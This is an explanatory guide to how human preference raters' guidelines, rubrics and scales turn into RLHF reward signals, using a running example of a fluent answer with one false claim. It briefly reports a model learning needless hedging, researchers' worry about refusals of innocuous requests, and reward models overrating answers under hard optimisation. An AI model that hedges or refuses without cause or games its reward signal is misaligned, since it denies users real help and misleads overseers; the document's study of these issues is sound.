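# Guidelines for human preference raters: helpfulness rubrics, rating scales and the limits of quick fact-checking

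## What preference raters do and how their ratings are used

AI companies pay preference raters, usually through contracting firms, to score or compare chatbot answers under written instructions. The rating guideline is the whole instruction document, including its criteria, scale, examples and checking duties. Companies use the ratings to train models and to measure whether a new version of a product beats the old one.

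A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages, and a model that does this well can still ignore a request, ramble or make things up. No formula can score a reply such as a list of ideas for enjoying one's job again, so companies ask raters which replies are better and train the model on their judgments. Whether raters notice false statements in the replies depends on what they know, how much time they have and how much checking the guidelines require.

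### One rating task from start to finish

A rater might compare two answers to a user's question about medicine or history. Answer A is fluent and well organised. It makes fifteen factual claims, meaning single statements that a checker could find true or false, and one of them is false. That claim might be a date that nobody will act on, or a dose that somebody will follow. Answer B is plainer, and everything in it is true. At the outset, the rater sees only the prompt and the two answers, and doesn't know that A contains an error or that B has none.

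The rater starts by reading the prompt, which may come from a real user. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes OpenAI contractors who pick a task from a dashboard and read a real ChatGPT conversation without the username, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier requests. The rater then has to guess what the user wanted, because she cannot ask them. The OpenAI contractors write this down in one sentence, according to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of Cox's report.

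Then she reads the answers against the guideline, especially its helpfulness rubric, which ties features of an answer to scores. Alba (2023) reported in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, based on leaked instructions for Gemini's predecessor, Bard, that Google's raters looked at specificity, freshness and coherence, among other things. How thoroughly the rater checks A's fifteen claims depends partly on the guideline and partly on how much time she has. Some tasks in Alba's documents had deadlines as short as three minutes.

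A rater either scores one answer by itself, which is called a pointwise rating, or judges which of two answers is better and often by how much, which is called a pairwise comparison. The OpenAI contractors score each of four answers from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). They also justify their choice in writing and note at least three points on which the answers match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants.

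If the rater misses the false claim, she prefers A because it has the better structure and, as far as she can tell, nothing wrong with it. If she notices the claim, she has to decide whether one false statement in fifteen outweighs the rest, and she may well pick A anyway. If she does, the record is the same as if she had missed the claim, and someone would have to read a written justification from her to tell the two cases apart.

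### From ratings to a trained model

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3, is the usual historical example of what happens to such records. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work in three steps.

OpenAI first used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This first dataset held about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors.

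In the second step, the contractors judged answers that the models had written. The dataset had about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how highly raters would score the answer. Training raises the number for the answer the contractor preferred, relative to the one she ranked lower.

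The third step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers one of about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answer, and an optimisation algorithm (here, PPO) adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained version, because optimising hard for the score tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A company can repeat them, with raters ranking answers from the newest model each time.

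In the third step, the reward model rates answers in place of the contractors, using only what it learned from their rankings. If contractors had ranked A above B, that ranking would have helped train the reward model to score answers like A highly, but given it no evidence about the false claim. To save money, only one contractor labelled most comparisons, so there was usually no second reader to correct a mistake. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a test on separate groups of contractors, reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors whose rankings they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%.

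The method worked very well by its own measure, which was raters' preferences. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on preferences doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate either. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain nothing that the text lacks, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also found gains at most model sizes on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that tests for false answers. But a rater judging a summary can check it against the source text, while a rater judging Answer A has no source text for checking its fifteen claims.

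Ouyang and colleagues also describe a guideline that may have influenced a model's behaviour. They had instructed contractors to reward epistemic humility, or candour about uncertainty, and InstructGPT then hedged on questions that hardly called for it. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that raters had favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference, but they did not run an experiment to confirm it.

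### Ratings that train and ratings that measure

A company can also collect ratings without training anything on them, as Google has done for years with its search engine. In a blog post written after October 2021, Google describes more than 10,000 search quality raters who work from public guidelines of more than 170 pages. In a typical test, a rater sees two sets of results for the same query, one from the current search engine and one from a version with a proposed change, and judges how well the pages in each match the query. The ratings help Google decide whether the change is an improvement, but they do not move any particular page up or down in the results.

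Google has answered criticism of its chatbot raters in much the same terms. After Alba's July 2023 report, which included complaints about rushed work on medical and legal questions, the company replied that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that some of the worried contractors may have been rating tone or presentation, not accuracy. In December 2024 the complaint was that contractors had to rate Gemini answers on subjects they did not know. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google replied that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work.

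These replies may be accurate, but the word "directly" leaves open whether the ratings were used in training. No single rating changed InstructGPT's output directly either, because the ratings were first used to train a reward model. In the same 2023 statement, Google said that raters used a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models", which could describe training as well as measurement. The contractors told Alba that they did not know where their feedback went.

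Ratings used for measurement also influence the product, but more slowly than ratings used for training. If raters prefer one version of a chatbot to another in side-by-side tests, the company has a reason to release that version. Before deciding, people at the company can weigh the ratings against other evidence, such as the separate factuality benchmark that Google pointed to in 2024. In RLHF, the reward model's score is used directly to adjust the chatbot, and a separate fact test can affect the result only if somebody has built it into the reward or runs it on the model afterwards.

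The same raters often do the work for both uses. OpenAI's 40 contractors produced the training data for InstructGPT and also carried out its main evaluations, although OpenAI changed which criteria came first for the evaluations. Google moved some of its search raters to rating chatbot answers in early 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, and some of them had as little as 60 seconds to review an answer.

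### The raters and the people who write their guidelines

Most of the raters in these reports are generalists on contract. The people rating Bard in 2023 worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour, and assessed answers on subjects from drug doses to state laws without expertise in them. Some raters did not set out to do this work. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reposts a September 2025 Guardian article that opens with a technical writer in Texas. A recruiter approached her in 2024 about a job as a "writing analyst", and in her first week she found that the job was to rate and moderate AI output.

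Companies also hire people with specialist training. GlobalLogic, the outsourcing firm that manages much of Google's rating work, employed "super raters" with advanced degrees, who evaluated and rewrote answers for Gemini and for the AI summaries in Google Search. The Tech Portal's *More than 200 contract workers cut from Google’s AI development teams* (2025) reports that super raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through staffing agencies often earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Generalists earned less. Many super raters were among the more than 200 contractors who lost their jobs in August 2025.

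Chatbot users also do a version of this task, without pay and usually without a guideline, when they press the thumbs-down button under an answer or vote between two unnamed models on a public comparison site.

The company that owns the model normally writes the guideline. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that the model therefore reflected their own preferences as well as the contractors'. A chat room can work for 40 people, but Google's Bard had thousands of contractors, who received everything through their employers and could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. Some raters don't even know whose model they are rating. One, who wrote SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, worked for several third-party firms and never found out. If a rater in that position finds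 the guideline unclear about A's false claim, she has to make up her own rule, and the next rater may make up a different one.

### The work in 2026

Reports from September 2026 show that human rating continues on a large scale. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors on Project Lily alone, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. A week later, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) cited an internal document according to which OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them only review the others' work. Pay has risen at least in places, as one North American worker on Project Lily reported earning more than $50 an hour. The same worker found the task "very rote" and said the guidelines were changeable and often contradicted themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts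 are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

OpenAI's contractors may not use AI to do their work, and the firms that employ them have dismissed people who did. The rule makes sense, because a company can get a model's opinion of an answer far more cheaply by asking the model directly than by paying a person to pass it on. Carelessness is harder to spot than AI use. One contractor who had rated for various AI companies told Cox about either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

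Companies also want models to judge answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hiring AI Answers & Search Quality Software Engineer* (2026) reproduces a Google job advertisement for an engineer whose duties include developing and improving "autoraters", which are models that grade answers in place of people. It is unclear from the advertisement how much of the grading autoraters do. Some tasks need neither a rater nor an autorater, because a script can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a program against its tests, and a developer can train on the result. No such script exists for the question that A and B answer, so a rater or an autorater still has to judge the two answers.

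## Choosing the criteria and saying which ones win

A rater who has spotted the false claim in Answer A still has to decide how much to lower the answer's rating for it. To do that, she needs a list of the qualities that make an answer helpful and a rule for what to do when they conflict. Published guidelines list much the same qualities, but they differ a good deal on which takes priority, and some leave that to the rater.

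### Breaking "helpful" into parts

The word "helpful" is a vague instruction on its own. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can rate consistently and still disagree with the others, so a company that checks its raters by showing them the same item twice won't notice the disagreement.

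For InstructGPT, OpenAI defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task, and gave its contractors a list of examples. A helpful answer uses clear language and addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. It doesn't ramble, repeat information from the question or assume that "football" means American football. If the instruction is too confusing to follow, it asks the user to clarify. OpenAI defined truthfulness and harmlessness separately. A truthful answer gives accurate information and does not mislead. Bad real-world advice counted as harmful, so a wrong dose in Answer A would be both untruthful and harmful, while a wrong date would usually be only untruthful.

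Nvidia's guideline is much longer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, includes it in the appendix. Raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. They also tick boxes to record what was wrong. For correctness, the boxes cover false information, missing information, a missed requirement in the prompt, an unwarranted refusal and an outdated answer.

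Raters use the complexity and length scores to describe an answer, not to judge its quality. A 5 for length means the answer is long for the question, whether the extra words are padding or useful detail. Irrelevant padding loses points for clarity, and an answer too short to include what the user needed loses points for completeness.

The volunteers on OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project that released its data in April 2023, worked from a shorter document. The *Guidelines* from LAION, the organisation behind the project, give quality a single scale, on which factual accuracy and helpfulness come "first and foremost", so a false claim and an unhelpful answer both lower the same score. The other scales are mostly for manner: serious or humorous, ordinary or creative, rude or polite, violent or harmless.

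### One overall judgment or several scores

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful. The crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. They also hoped that a large and varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller set checked more carefully.

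Nathan Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) left even more to the rater. Raters used a slider from 1 to 8 to show which of two answers was more helpful, meaning "whatever answer you personally find more useful". The faults he listed were answers that merely promise to do the task, turn into an invented conversation, or break off before the end. He based the instructions partly on OpenAI's but dropped the part about truthfulness, so a rater could follow them exactly without considering whether an answer's claims were true.

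An overall judgment is quick and can take in qualities that nobody thought to list. It can also work reasonably well. Bai and colleagues report that their larger models did better on TruthfulQA after training on the crowdworkers' choices, and they attribute the gains in honesty to having told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful". But the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with similar projects, including InstructGPT. The loose definition may not be the only reason for the low agreement, since Anthropic chose its regular crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations and did not screen them for agreement.

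The bigger drawback is that a bare preference for A doesn't show whether the rater noticed the false claim, whereas a score of 2 for correctness does. Separate scores also let a company later change how much correctness counts without paying for new ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate scores for answers that have both strengths and weaknesses, because a rater making a single judgment tends to go by whichever feature stands out. In Answer A, that feature could easily be the structure. If a company still needs an overall judgment, they suggest telling raters how to weigh the criteria, for example by putting accuracy ahead of fluency. They offer this guidance as a starting point, based on survey research and their own analysis of rating data.

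Scoring each quality separately takes longer, and somebody still has to combine the scores. OpenAI and Nvidia both chose to collect a mixture of specific and overall judgments. InstructGPT's contractors gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about specific faults, and then ranked the answers. Nvidia's raters score the separate qualities first, then give an overall helpfulness score and justify it in 50 to 250 words. No formula combines the separate scores into the overall one, so the rater decides how much each quality counts.

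### Priority orders

OpenAI gave its contractors two different priority orders for InstructGPT. When producing training data, they were to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could have compared the same two responses and preferred one for the training data and the other in the evaluation. The reward model learned from the training data, where helpfulness came first. OpenAI's researchers were looking for ways to put truthfulness first in training too, mainly by having the model refuse some requests, but they worried that it would start refusing innocuous ones.

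Under an exception in the evaluation instructions, the more helpful answer should win if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. Without an exception like this, a priority order can rank an answer with no errors and almost no content above a thorough one that gets a single date wrong. But raters have to decide what "much" and "slightly" mean, and they may not agree.

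Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from a company that supplies raters, put helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness. Raters also have to explain any trade-off in writing, which at least shows whether they noticed the error. The table below applies each order to the running example and assumes that the rater has spotted A's false claim and otherwise finds A somewhat more helpful than B.

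| Guideline | What comes first | Which answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT training data | Helpfulness, ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness | A |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT evaluations | Truthfulness and harmlessness, with an exception for low-stakes tasks | B, because A is not much more helpful |
| Mercor | Helpfulness, then accuracy, then harmlessness | A |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness and honesty together, with a warning never to reward a falsehood | B |
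| LAION | Accuracy and helpfulness together | Unclear |
| Wang and colleagues | Overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity | Depends on the overall scores |

Nvidia's guidelines put the overall helpfulness score first, and it should determine how strongly the rater prefers one answer. Correctness comes second, with following the user's instructions ranked above factual accuracy, and clarity comes third. Length and complexity should matter only when two answers are tied on everything else. Another rule applies more directly to the running example. If one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, the correct one is "much better", but that rating also requires a gap of at least two points in overall helpfulness. A rater who has given both answers a 4 must therefore lower A's score or treat the mistake as minor.

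Raters don't seem to treat length purely as a tie-breaker. Wang and colleagues searched raters' short written justifications for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4% of them, clarity in 49.5%, and length or detail in 31.2%. In science and engineering tasks, the figure for correctness rose to 62.4%. The length words included "detailed" and "thorough", so some of those raters were probably praising completeness, and mentioning length doesn't prove that it decided the rating. Even so, nearly a third is a high share for a quality that should rarely affect the choice.

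### Weights and caps

With weights, every criterion counts towards the score, but some can count for more. The simplest scheme weights them equally and takes the average. Suppose the user asked how much of a medicine to take, and answer A's only false claim is the dose. The rater catches the error and scores both answers on five criteria.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 5 |
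| Following instructions | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness | 5 | 4 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
| Tone | 5 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4.4** | **4.2** |

Answer A, which gives the wrong dose, wins even though the rater found the error and marked the answer down heavily for it. A scores three points lower on correctness but one point higher on each of the other four criteria, so its total is still higher.

The result depends partly on how many criteria the rubric uses for qualities other than correctness. If clarity and tone become a single criterion, the two answers tie at 4.25. If completeness also merges with following instructions, B wins 4.33 to 4.0. Adding another criterion for style or presentation means each false claim lowers the score less, even if nobody meant to make correctness less important.

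Giving correctness more weight also helps. If correctness counts k times as much as each of the other four criteria, A's average is (2k + 20)/(k + 4) and B's is (5k + 16)/(k + 4). B wins when k is greater than 4/3, so double weight is enough. But if the rater is more lenient and gives A a 3 for correctness, double weight produces only a tie. If she gives it a 4, B wins only when k is greater than 4. Whoever chooses the weight therefore has to guess how severely raters will mark.

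A cap avoids this problem. Under a rule such as "no score above 2 if the main claim is false", A gets a 2 and B keeps its 4.2, however polished A is and however many criteria the rubric contains. But raters have to agree on which claim is the main one, and two answers that both hit the cap get the same score, so raters need another way to choose between them. A cap also doesn't help if the rater misses the error. If she believes the dose is right, she gives A a 5 for correctness as well, and A beats B by 5.0 to 4.2.

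None of the guidelines compared here caps the overall score when an answer's main claim is false, although Anthropic's instruction never to reward certain made-up answers comes close. Nvidia's guidelines have fixed deductions for replying in the wrong language but none for a false statement. If the question is in Chinese, a reply in English loses two points for clarity and a reply in Japanese loses four, and the overall helpfulness score falls accordingly.

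*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a weighting scheme for research reports, in a prompt that has a model write the criteria for a specific question. Key criteria have a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional touches of style or depth 1 or 2. Common errors have a weight of -1 or -2. The prompt defines a report that fails a key criterion as invalid, but it doesn't cap that report's score and gives the criterion only its weight of 5. If a developer adds up the weights, a report can make up for a missing key fact by meeting an important criterion and an optional one, and an optional criterion worth 2 can cancel out the largest penalty for an error.

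### Cases that a rubric has to settle

**Minor and major errors.** In an example from Nvidia's guideline, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first answer, despite its two errors, because the user asked who won. Under OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT, contractors comparing two similarly helpful answers with different faults instead asked which answer was more likely to harm the user, and marked a tie if they couldn't tell.

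These tests usually give the same result, but not always. If a user asks what to pack for a trip and the answer mentions a wrong dose of malaria tablets in passing, the mistake has little to do with the question but is still the most dangerous line in the answer. A rubric needs both tests to deal with such a mistake. Nvidia mostly avoided the problem by having raters flag, rather than score, requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. A reward model trained on this dataset therefore learns little about errors in the fields where they can do the most damage.

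OpenAI's example of a question with a false premise was "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" She never did, and a good answer has to say so. Replying that the reasons are not totally clear would be misleading. If a question is only badly worded, the answer should respond to what the user meant. According to Wang and colleagues, raters should generally prefer an answer that corrects a false premise. But the checkbox for failing to correct one comes under clarity, and applies only if the failure makes the answer confusing or misleading. An answer that accepts the false premise may still be easy to read, so two careful raters could deduct points for it under different criteria.

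Rubrics need rules about refusals because a refusal contains few claims that could be false. If correctness had a high enough weight and nothing counted against refusing, the model's safest course would be to answer very little. Nvidia's raters can score an answer as low as 1 for correctness if it makes no attempt at the task without good reason. If the request is impossible, or the model is not supposed to fulfil it, an answer that explains why can still earn a 5 for helpfulness. LAION told volunteers writing replies not to dodge a question unless answering would break the guidelines.

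**Admitted uncertainty.** LAION has the clearest rule, which ranks a reply that admits to not knowing below a correct reply and above an incorrect one. If the admission did not rank above an incorrect reply, a model would lose nothing by guessing. But a rater who believes a wrong answer will rank it above the reply that admitted not knowing. LAION therefore told volunteers to skip a rating if they could not work out whether a reply was valid, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option that raters can use without penalty.

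Credit for admitting uncertainty should also depend on whether the uncertainty is warranted. InstructGPT's hedging over the cannonball and the pumpkin may have come from raters who rewarded doubt whether or not it was justified. Nvidia's rule on outdated answers is more precise. An answer that says Spain has won the men's European Championship three times loses points for correctness, because Spain won a fourth in July 2024. An answer that says three "as of July 2021" doesn't lose those points, though the rater marks both answers as outdated.

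### Anchors and worked examples

A good anchor describes something a rater can look for. On Nvidia's correctness scale, an answer that earns a 4 may leave out a little information but contains nothing misleading or made up. A 3 covers a mixture of correct and incorrect information, including minor fabrications. A rater who finds a false claim in Answer A can give it no more than a 3, and another rater who finds the same claim should give it a similar score.

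The anchors for overall helpfulness are vaguer. An answer earns a 4 if it is mostly what the user was looking for, with some room for improvement, and only the description of a 5 mentions accuracy. A rater could therefore give answer A a 3 for correctness and a 4 overall without breaking any rule. This matters because she ranks the answers by overall score first. The guideline's writer could close this gap by adding a sentence about false claims to each overall anchor.

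Worked examples help with cases that a short description can't cover. Anthropic's expanded instructions, which Bai and colleagues reproduce in part, include one in which a user wants their cat and new dog to get along. One sample reply gushes about the pets and asks for a fuller description, which is friendly but doesn't help. Another links to a website that probably doesn't exist. A third cites an invented statistic and confidently recommends feeding the animals side by side, and a fourth claims to have asked its son Cody. The good reply recommends introducing the animals slowly, giving each a safe space and seeing a professional if there is serious trouble. A comment under each reply explains why it is good or bad. The bad replies are pleasant to read, so studying them gives raters practice in telling a warm or confident tone from actual help.

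Examples can go out of date. In another of Anthropic's examples, a reply quotes a price of $317 for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta on October 8th. Anthropic calls this reply "terrible" because the model had no internet access and couldn't have known the price. Many chatbots can now search the web, so the same reply from one of them might be correct. A rater who had learned only to distrust exact prices would mark it down even if the price was right.

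The same example also contains a mistake. In the reply that Anthropic liked best, the model states that it has no access to current prices and estimates a fare of a few hundred dollars, based on a distance of roughly two thousand miles. The comment underneath praises the reply as correct and appropriately humble, but Dallas is only a little over 700 miles from Atlanta. The error is minor and the fare estimate is reasonable, but nobody caught the mistake before it went into instructions that warned crowdworkers about made-up facts. Worked examples need fact-checking before raters see them, since raters will treat their contents as the standard.

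## Choosing the scale and turning ratings into a training signal

Guideline writers have to choose a scale before writing its anchors. Raters can score answers one at a time or compare two, using a few labelled points or a continuous slider, and they may or may not be allowed to call a tie. These choices matter most when a rater has noticed the false claim in Answer A, because they affect how much of her objection reaches the reward model.

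### Scoring answers singly or in pairs

A pointwise rating shows how good an answer is on its own. If a rater gives A a 2 and B a 1, a developer can see that both are poor, whereas "A is better" could equally describe two excellent answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, also point out that researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. In their dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models, and every reply has a score.

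Comparisons pick up smaller differences than separate scores do. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters both score and compare the same pairs of answers for a forerunner of the Nvidia dataset described above. Raters first scored each answer, using the same five attributes and five-point scales as the later dataset. Then they chose the better answer and marked how much better it was. The two kinds of rating mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in helpfulness scores and the preference. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Raters also agreed somewhat more on preferences than on helpfulness scores, though filtering out outliers raised this agreement considerably.

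Wang and colleagues also measured what a developer loses by converting scores into comparisons. They trained one reward model on converted scores and another on comparisons that raters had made themselves. On RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the model trained on converted scores got 92.9 and the one trained on real comparisons got 93.7. The difference was larger when they trained chatbots directly on the pairs, without a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline, the chatbot trained on converted scores got 32.6 and the one trained on real comparisons got 40.4. Scores can be converted into comparisons, as Kirk and colleagues say, but the conversion loses information.

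Meta's main reason for using comparisons was more practical: they let its researchers collect the widest variety of prompts. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the chat models it released that year, describes how raters wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two versions of the model. The researchers collected more than a million comparisons this way.

### How many points

Google Search's "Needs Met" scale is a forerunner of the scales for chatbot answers. Raters move a slider to show how well a search result serves the user. Google (2025) defines five points on the scale (Fails to Meet, Slightly Meets, Moderately Meets, Highly Meets and Fully Meets), but raters can also choose ratings in between, such as "Highly Meets+", and some worked examples accept a range. Google simplified the scale's definitions in November 2023 (Google, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines update*, 2023).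 The September 2025 edition of the guidelines added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*, 2025).

The scale deals with accuracy most clearly at its two ends. Fully Meets is only for queries where nearly everyone wants the same specific result, such as a restaurant's phone number, and the rater must check facts like this for accuracy before giving that rating. At the other end, a result that says a man named Werner Bösendörfer invented stairs gets Fails to Meet. Most queries cannot have a Fully Meets result, and a question that takes fifteen claims to answer is unlikely to be an exception. A rater using this scale for Answer A would therefore rarely have to do the accuracy check that the top rating requires. Google describes results with the middle rating,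 Moderately Meets, as not inaccurate, and if she took that literally, she would have to rate A Slightly Meets or lower for a single wrong date.

For comparisons, the number of points on the scale determines how many strengths of preference a rater can express. Meta's raters had four: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better/unsure". These distinctions seem to be informative. Guessing would match raters' choices on 50% of pairs, while the finished helpfulness reward model matched them on 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better/unsure".

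Adding points at the weak end of the scale would therefore have gained Meta very little. The scale stayed the same, but as the chatbot improved from one weekly batch to the next, its answers became harder to tell apart, so the share of pairs marked "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell.

### Ties and forced choices

A comparison scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so raters can't call a tie as they can on an odd-numbered scale. Nvidia's 2024 raters had three strengths of preference in each direction and no midpoint, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look for small differences instead of staying neutral. Some raters still wrote in their justifications that the answers were equal. The guideline told them to choose the shorter answer if everything else was tied, so some preferences in the data may be based on length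 alone.

Raters could also mark both answers as invalid, but only for egregious errors. In the guideline's example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Without this option, a rater would have had to reward one of the wrong answers. The researchers left pairs marked invalid out of training, so the reward model got no signal that both answers were wrong.

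Meta also forced a choice, but its weakest preference rating, "negligibly better/unsure", covers two different situations. A rater might choose it after checking A and B carefully and finding little difference, or because they can't tell whether A's medical claims are true. The "unsure" option that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would have separated these cases. When Meta compared its finished model with competitors, it used a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. The difference makes sense because a tie is useful in an evaluation, but the usual training method needs a winner to learn from.

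### Labelled points or a slider

A labelled point on a scale gives raters a shared description, but every answer that fits the description gets the same score. A slider records finer differences, but raters have to decide what each position means. Kirk and colleagues used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Their software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants, so that they wouldn't fix on a number or try to match scores they had given in earlier conversations. Participants had no guideline on what makes a reply good, because the researchers wanted personal views, often on controversial subjects.

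Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders have drawbacks. Placing a reply on a slider takes more thought than picking a winner, which makes each person's scores noisier, and a 70 from one person may not mean the same as a 70 from another. Researchers may want to study these differences when the ratings reflect opinions on abortion or immigration. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same dataset for experiments on fitting chatbots to individual users. The differences are a nuisance when raters are judging facts, because one participant might take five points off for a wrong date and another forty, and neither would be breaking a rule if the scale has no anchor.

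### From a comparison to a reward

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model to turn those comparisons into scores. It assigns each answer a positive strength, s, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of their combined strength, s_A / (s_A + s_B). If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, that probability is 75%.

A reward model can return any number, including a negative one, so the formula uses e^r as the strength of an answer with reward r. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) then gives

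P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. The chance is 73% if A's reward is higher by 1 and 95% if it is higher by 3.

Training looks for rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. When a rater prefers A, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

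loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

The loss is close to zero if the reward model scores A well above B, and large if it scores B well above A. Its slope with respect to r_A is −(1 − σ(r_A − r_B)). This is always negative, so lowering the loss means raising A's reward. The slope for r_B has the same size and the opposite sign, so B's reward falls. The formula does not include the rater's reasons.

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both would leave every prediction unchanged. This makes a single reward hard to interpret. On RewardBench, the rewards from Wang and colleagues' best reward model ranged from about −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one. In *Llama 2*, however, the reward models' average scores rose with raters' quality ratings on a seven-point scale, and the researchers concluded that they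 could use the rewards as pointwise scores.

### Using the strength of a preference

The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strongly a rater preferred A. Meta's researchers added a margin, m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B − m)

The loss now falls below the value a tie would have without the margin only when the reward model scores A more than m above B. Meta tried small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0) for its four levels of preference strength.

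Wang and colleagues moved m outside the logarithm and called the result the scaled Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −m log σ(r_A − r_B)

If m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", this has the same effect as training the reward model on a "much better" pair three times.

Regression uses pointwise scores instead. The reward model predicts the score a rater would give, and the loss for A is the squared error, (r_A − y_A)², where y_A is the rater's actual score. Because the predictions stay on the raters' scale, a developer can interpret a single score on its own.

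Suppose the reward model gives A and B the same reward, and a rater who has missed the false claim marks A "slightly better". The table shows how strongly each loss pushes A's reward up, measured by the size of its slope. It includes the stronger marks for comparison and uses Nvidia's values for m.

| Rater's mark | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly better (m = 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
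| A better (m = 2) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| A much better (m = 3) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

If training could adjust the two rewards directly, with a step size of 0.1, the plain loss would move A's reward from 0 to 0.05 and B's from 0 to −0.05, raising the predicted chance that a rater prefers A from 50% to 52.5%. For a rating of "slightly better", the scaled loss would also give 52.5%, and the margin loss would give 53.6%. In practice, a training step changes the reward model's parameters, so it also affects the rewards of other answers that resemble A.

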